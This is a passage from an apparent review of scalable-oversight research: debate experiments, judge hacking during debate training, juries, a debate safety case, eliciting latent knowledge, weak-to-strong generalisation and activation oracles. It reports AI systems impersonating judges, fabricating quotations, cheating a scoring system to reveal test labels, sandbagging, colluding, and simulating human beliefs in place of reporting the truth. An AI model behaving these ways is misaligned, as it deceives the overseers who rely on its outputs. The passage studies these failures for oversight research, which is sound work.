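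A fairer comparison gives the judge both sides without letting them answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried this with a model judge and debaters that had trained to win. They found these accuracies:

| What the judge had | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
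| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9.0 points on both sets of questions. Judges who read two opposing consultants together gained 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from hearing both sides, and the exchange between them added a few points on hard questions.

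Debate can also be compared with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it picks as correct. This baseline is harder to beat because a capable model is usually right. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a text hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. In the other tasks, the two methods were about equal.

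These averages hide a difference: judges noticed the model's wrong answers far more often in a debate than in a consultancy, but did somewhat better with consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer. A developer who wants to find a model's mistakes may reasonably accept that tradeoff, because a judge who simply agrees with the model can't teach it anything new. Elasky and colleagues also found gains from debate over a form of open consultancy, so debate's advantage does not depend entirely on forcing a consultant to lie.

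Deferring to the model can also be a strong strategy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a one-turn debate in which it argued for each answer were right 73% of the time. The debates may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers.

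Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. The researchers suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This would improve their scores without requiring them to catch the model's mistakes, but it would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than they did about everything. The difference in length is not conclusive evidence of this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

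Their main experiment gave people much more time. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and could check GPT-4's answers online. After this research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Having the model suggest research questions did not help overall. An oversight method most needs to help in this situation, where the judge has good reason to trust the model but the model is wrong.

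### Whether models can stand in for human judges

Model judges let researchers run experiments that would be impractical with people. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls, while Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies over several months. Results from model judges are useful for human oversight only if models and people respond to debates in similar ways.

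Human and AI judges sometimes show similar results. In Khan and colleagues' study, both were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy and least accurate alone, although people were more accurate than AI judges in all three conditions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people and an ordinary GPT-4o judge had almost the same accuracy after a debate, at 70.1% and 69.8%.

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human judges were equally accurate but often made different mistakes. The model agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of verdicts. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so the model's mistakes only weakly predict a person's. Instructing the model to imitate a judge's background and beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5% but did not make it agree with people more often after a debate.

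Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people, but its effect on models varied widely. When the models were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

One reason is that many of the models already knew the facts, so debate had little to add and the dishonest side had more chances to mislead them. The researchers tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold false beliefs, but a model instructed this way may not change its mind as a mistaken person does. Another reason, Kenton and colleagues suggest, is that developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge arguments. Training a model specifically as a judge might therefore narrow the difference.

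Models also have biases that people may not share. Khan and colleagues' model judges favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, so the researchers limited the length of arguments and showed the judges every debate in both orders. Human judges have weaknesses too. In 38% of their mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

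## Training models by debate

Most of the experiments above used untrained debaters. Training models by debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, is a harder test because it reinforces any argument that wins, even one that wins because the judge makes a mistake.

Suppose a judge rejects 99% of false arguments. That looks reliable if the debater makes one attempt. But a debater that tries 300 unrelated false arguments has a

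$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

chance of finding one that the judge accepts, and training then makes similar arguments more common. A judge's accuracy on ordinary arguments is therefore a poor guide to how it will hold up in training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges of school mathematics are easy to exploit in this way if they have only a prompt to guide them. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, with no elaborate tricks.

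Debate is supposed to help because when Alice finds an argument that would fool the judge, her opponent Bob earns a reward for finding and exposing the flaw. But Bob's reward also comes from the judge, so he may learn to fool the judge too.

An early test resembled the experiments with hidden stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael assigned each debater one of two answers and trained it on pairs of speeches, one more persuasive to the judge than the other. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after this training. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

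### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 study of untrained debates.) Each training step goes as follows:

1. Alice reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
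3. In some versions, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. A judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
5. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
6. The training procedure makes the better-rewarded responses more probable.

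Alice and Bob are one model with two different prompts, so each update changes both. The judge is a separate, weaker model that never changes.

To find out how a single turn affects the reward, the procedure picks one turn at random, generates several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. If it picks Bob's critique, for example, Alice's solution stays the same, so any consistent difference in reward comes from the critique. It then updates the model using only the versions of that turn.

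No training step uses the correct answers, which the researchers kept for measuring the results. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first response matters after training. Bob is there to improve the reward, like a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. He may even lie, as long as Alice ends up giving better answers.

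### What debate changed

The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

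Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge scored Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the correct one. Training this way gives a rough estimate of how well the model could do with a perfect reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
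| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the imperfect judge and the perfect reward:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only about two percentage points. It comes from four training runs with debate and three without, and the reference figure of 77.3% comes from a single run. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

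The difference was larger after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but with Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had begun to fall, so keeping accuracy near its peak makes the method more useful than a two-point gain alone would.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

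$$(t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{v(1-v)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, a share $s$ is right, and the judge accepts a share $v$. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, can be high even when the verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, when Alice solves 75% of the problems, a judge that accepts every answer is right 75% of the time.

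Without Bob, this coefficient fell steadily because, as the transcripts show, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in which she impersonated the judge or the absent Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

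Alice developed these habits less with Bob, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, which sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Some versions of Bob's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often followed it early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him nothing.

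The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without Bob. Apparently, Alice could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This is a weak test, since a model that follows an instruction to be wrong may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

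### Why the critiques had to be short

These results depend on a length limit that is not part of the theory of debate. Bob's critiques could be at most 50, 100 or 150 words long, depending on the run. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

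Alice can't learn if Bob, the critic, always wins. If right solutions win 10% of the verdicts and wrong ones win 2%, the judge is far too harsh, but training still favours right solutions. If Bob becomes so persuasive that neither kind ever wins, Alice gets the same reward whatever she writes.

Bob moves second, so he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any critique he might write. The word limit offsets this advantage, but it also leaves Bob no room to explain some errors, which take more than 150 words. Even at 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

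Other ways of helping the judge did worse than having no critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. When Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Debate can work for superhuman models only if it helps judges that cannot solve the problems themselves. The researchers therefore weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit this judge very quickly. A critique from Bob slowed this down, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal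 judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

The debates themselves were less impressive. When Bob argued before the weakened judge and Alice could not reply, Bob routinely made up quotations from her solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, Bob did much the same, and she answered with capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics, perhaps because it had seen a reply to Bob's claims.

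In another experiment, the researchers trained only Bob and rewarded him using the correct answers. He learned to say whether Alice was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could therefore learn to recognise errors but had trouble getting the judge to accept them, either because the judge rarely moved from its initial view or because its verdicts varied too much for him to learn from.

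The task may make judging harder than necessary. The judge has to decide whether Alice's *final answer* is right, and a faulty solution can end in a correct answer, so the judge may need to solve the problem itself even after Bob exposes a faulty step. In the theory of debate, finding one faulty step is supposed to be enough to settle the debate.

### Two experiments with different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment on debaters based on the model Qwen3-30B. Accuracy rose in that experiment too, and with a weak judge it rose more than in training without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

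The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in that experiment, and the judge could already assess them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), to leave it room to improve. Kenton's team gave their own model harder problems and unlimited private reasoning, and tightly limited only what Bob could show the judge. Any of these differences could explain why their judge held up better.

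The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study the same dynamics. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then asked a judge $J$ to score every pair. Choosing the best from a larger sample stands in for more training. With unlimited samples, the proposer would choose the solution $a$ that does best against its most damaging critique $c$:

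$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater on 28 questions drawn from programming, visual logic puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

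Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than an ordinary one, made almost no difference. If the same holds in real training, much of debate's benefit could come from a critic that merely follows instructions, and competition between two improving players would matter less than debate's proponents assumed. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive because its method could not detect small effects and the problems may have been too easy.

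In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment never updated a model, so a trick found on one problem could not carry over to the next. Tricks do carry over in real training, where Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge transferred to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, presumably because one trick can work on almost any problem. A fixed critic might therefore be enough until the proposer learns a trick that the critic always misses.

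| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing the best of many samples |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Difficulty | Much room to improve | Mostly solved at the start | Mainly problems solved less than 60% of the time |
| Effect of adding a critic | Higher accuracy, stable judge | Higher accuracy with a weak judge, but more right answers rejected | Usually higher accuracy |
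| Effect of optimising the critic | Apparently essential | Harsh, unfounded critiques | No clear effect |

### Juries as a remedy for judge hacking

Voudouris and colleagues (2026, discussed by Carro and colleagues) argue that a judge has to be reliable on every claim a debater could learn to make, because training teaches debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Replacing the judge with a jury could make its mistakes harder to find. Suppose each of three judges accepts 1% of false arguments, independently of the others. A false argument then wins a majority with probability

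$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

A debater would need about 10,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of hacking the jury, compared with 300 for a single judge. The jury slows judge hacking, but a long training run can easily include 10,000 attempts.

If all three judges accept the same false arguments, 300 attempts are still enough. Voudouris and colleagues predict that a majority vote will preserve shared mistakes however large the jury is, and Carro and colleagues saw this happen with panels of copies of one model. Even different models can have similar weaknesses. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge jury from five small models, and the best was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

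*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also concludes that using larger or more varied judges does not solve the problem when an answer is harder to check than to make plausible. It recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. A persuasive solution then cannot influence the judge's answer, but this helps only when the judge can reach a good answer on its own. The study tested judges without an opposing debater, and describes debate as a separate remedy that may complement this one.

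### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) outlined one for UK AISI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developers use debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument depends on four claims, all of which must be true.

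**The agent has become good at debate.** Training can only reward strategies that the agent tries, so the developers need some guarantee that it has explored enough of them. Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training debate each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, with no sign that they were cycling between strategies. This suggests that training had converged, but the debaters could still have been far from the best possible play, and Bob's slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth suggests that they were.

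**An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This claim has the least support. It fails if the judge has exploitable weaknesses or if the honest side can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator games and report that incentives went wrong even with rewards designed to fit the theory. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so training has to start with models that don't collude. The mathematics experiment also measured whether Alice was correct, which is different from whether she was honest, since an honest model can be wrong and a model that is right about mathematics may still lie about its own research.

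**The agent will not become much less honest in use.** Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debate training after deployment, so that it covers the new kinds of work the agent encounters. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy held steady over many training steps, but the held-back problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the work changed.

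**The company's use of the agent can tolerate some errors.** An agent with an independent 1% chance of being dishonest on each task will almost certainly be dishonest at least once in 1,000 tasks. This may be acceptable if sabotaging a research programme takes many false results and colleagues repeat the important experiments, but not if a single action could be disastrous. Debate experiments cannot settle this claim, because it depends on how the company uses the agent.

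### How far better grading can go

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. They see accurate grading mainly as a way to keep bad habits from forming. A coding agent rewarded for altering the tests may learn the broader lesson that the end justifies the means. If a critic catches the cheating, the agent isn't rewarded for it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will teach a model to exploit the judge's errors unless something in the training counteracts this.

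Others doubt that this kind of work can keep up with superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, by then chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a better debate protocol would not be enough, because the institutions using it would still fail at the rest of the problem.

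Christiano, who helped invent both amplification and debate, takes a position between these two. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to their November interview, that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks each current approach, on its own, is at least as likely to fail as to keep a superintelligence under control. Those generations may also pass quickly, since he sees a one in three chance that within a year, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

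Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out a solution to alignment themselves as they speed up AI research. People would then have to judge whether the solution was sound, with no known correct answer to check it against and without knowing whether the systems proposing it were honest.

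## Training the helper on questions that can be checked

Even a perfectly judged debate can leave out much of what a model has learned. Suppose a model trained on a billion medical records classifies a mole in a photograph as probably cancerous. The only basis for this may be that similar moles in the records usually turned out to be cancerous.

Alice and Bob could debate this claim as they debated the number of primes, halving the records in dispute until, after about 30 steps, the judge looks at a single record. The judge's part is easy, but the debaters have to go through a billion records to know which half to dispute, and go through them again for the next claim. It may also be impossible to put the similarity into words, and then the judge can't tell whether the last record counts.

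Barnes says the argument would need branches as large as the whole training dataset wherever such a claim came up. Decomposition has the same problem. According to Barnes, developers can go through the data each time, discard the answer and so waste what the model has learned, or trust the answer and hope it is right. Imitative generalization, the subject of the next section, is an attempt at a better option.

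A simpler remedy is to train the helper on questions that people can check, rewarding it for correct answers, and hope that it stays honest on the rest.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this can fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera would show if a possible plan were carried out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good.

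Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false image, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can see what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

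- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Person's answer | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
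| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a convincing fake image | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever the person is right, so they earn the same score on those questions. They differ only where the person is wrong, and the developers try to keep those questions out of training because their labels would be wrong too. If some are included by mistake, they favour the human simulator. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches 99% of them.

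Training might still produce the direct translator. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so looking it up may be the easiest thing for a reporter to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that it would usually fail.

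### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

One way to expose a reporter that simulates a human observer is to collect correct labels for cases that would fool the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with it and then write the labels. If this person exploits a software flaw that the observer doesn't think of, the reporter will answer wrongly. This method can fail if the reporter instead simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of. That reporter would do well in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

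AI assistants could help people understand more physics, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all work as intended. Their counterexample, which is close to Barnes's argument, is that training a network on data may take much less compute than working out some kinds of knowledge in a form people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, for instance, might take far less compute to train than a model that can explain why each protein folds as it does. With similar compute, people would understand less than the predictor had learned, and a reporter could simulate the best-informed person available.

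Other fixes add a penalty during training for features that a human simulator is likely to have:

| Penalise reporters that | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| are complex | A human simulator has to contain a model of everything the person understands | If the predictor works in very unfamiliar terms, such as individual atoms, translation may be even more complex |
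| use a lot of computation | The predictor has already done the work that the direct translator needs | Looking through a vast predictor may take longer than simulating a person, if the training cases are easy for people |
| rely on the last things the predictor computes | A human simulator needs the finished video | A reporter may be able to tell early on what people will believe |
| work with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor | A human simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
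| give inconsistent answers to similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only when people could notice it | A reporter can learn to look consistent on every check that people know how to make |

In the third counterexample, a thief rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so needs less of the predictor's computation than an honest one.

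The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can get around this too, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

The penalties still disadvantage a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some version of the computation penalty works. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method can solve the problem in the worst case.

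### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments can test whether real models become human simulators. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a test called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, a larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers check both against the correct answers. The larger model resembles a human simulator if it copies the small model's mistakes, but if it does better than the small model, it has drawn on knowledge of its own.

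The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 65%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to raise this figure using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to say which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

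The agents' best method also did well on mathematics and programming problems. Another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some cheated, for example by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of this would be possible on questions that nobody can judge, because there would be no score.

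A small model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. Language models are trained on far more text about what people believe than about the mistakes of one particular small model. A student model might therefore imitate human mistakes much more easily, which would make the human simulator a bigger problem than these experiments suggest.

### Training without any labels

If human labels teach a model to imitate people, another option is to train it without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of claims and then trained it on those labels. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict one another.

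Suppose the claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. Of the remaining labellings, the one that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless is the most natural for the model, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness.

The algorithm gives each set of labels $D$ the score

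$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that label, $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises.

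The researchers compared models trained on these labels with models trained on reference labels:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
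| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the method drew out an ability that human labels would have obscured. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

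The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the idea of a good poem suggests that it should mention the sun.

For oversight, the greater danger is a wrong concept that stands out more than the right one. "What most people believe" is a coherent concept, so labels based on it would also predict one another well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's expectations already approximate well how the data arose. Whether this condition holds is hard to know on questions that nobody can judge.

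### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under less favourable conditions. Some of their methods used no labels. In another, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on easy number comparisons and then applied it to harder questions. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

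**A prominent feature can mislead most methods.** In one test, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points. In another test, meant to sort political statements by factual accuracy, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

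**Almost all the training examples are of one kind.** The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on sequences of which 99% or 100% were safe. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. No method that used these training sequences scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

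**Some questions have no definite answer.** When the researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, the methods gave about equally confident verdicts on both.

Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. The study did not test methods that retrain the whole model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used, so those may be more robust. The result with the agreeable character is still worrying, since labels that follow a character's opinion are much like the answers of a human simulator. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because developers would use these methods when they had no correct labels to test against.

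### Questions that a program can answer

A program can answer many questions about how an AI model behaves by running the model, so a helper can train on these questions without people supplying the answers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an oversight model on a huge number of such questions.

One example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To find out whether a model sandbags on a certain kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, a program does the following:

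1. It has one AI model write 20 tasks of that kind.
2. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. It has another AI model rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. It reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The oversight model trains on the results of many programs. It learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others, so it can also work backwards and suggest kinds of task on which the gap would exceed 1.5 points. A person can then check the suggestion by running the program. The plan is to train first on many experiments, then on harder problems with verified answers, and finally on questions in ordinary English.

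Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because the right answer is whatever the program outputs. That is true of the output, but the program may not measure what the person wanted to know, so someone still has to judge whether it is a good version of the question. If the model under study writes shorter replies when it sees the label, and the rater prefers long ones, the program will wrongly indicate sandbagging. If the model treats all 20 tasks as tests with or without the label, it may do badly both times and show no gap.

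### Reading a model's activations

A helper can also examine the internal state of the model it reports on. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that hold its intermediate results. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language.

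The training used about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others asked for a simple fact about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from models like these, so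 some of what they learned from checkable questions carried over.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made things up when asked for details. The oracles had been trained mostly to guess nearby words, so many apparent successes could be explained by them reconstructing the text and answering from that. A judge could have answered the same questions by reading the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) estimates that about half of free-text answers were too generic to check.

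An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will examine, which can give it the same blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. An oracle built from either model tended to miss that model's own fixation but detected the other one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes between what the activations contain and what the oracle can put into words. An oracle that reports nothing suspicious may have missed something.

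In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together without needing questions and answers. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true.

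### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the strongest results so far for a helper trained on checkable questions. The researchers gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behavior in its normal role as an assistant. Both roles use the same network, so the observer has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers. The assistant does not see the observer's replies.

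The observer trained on two kinds of question:

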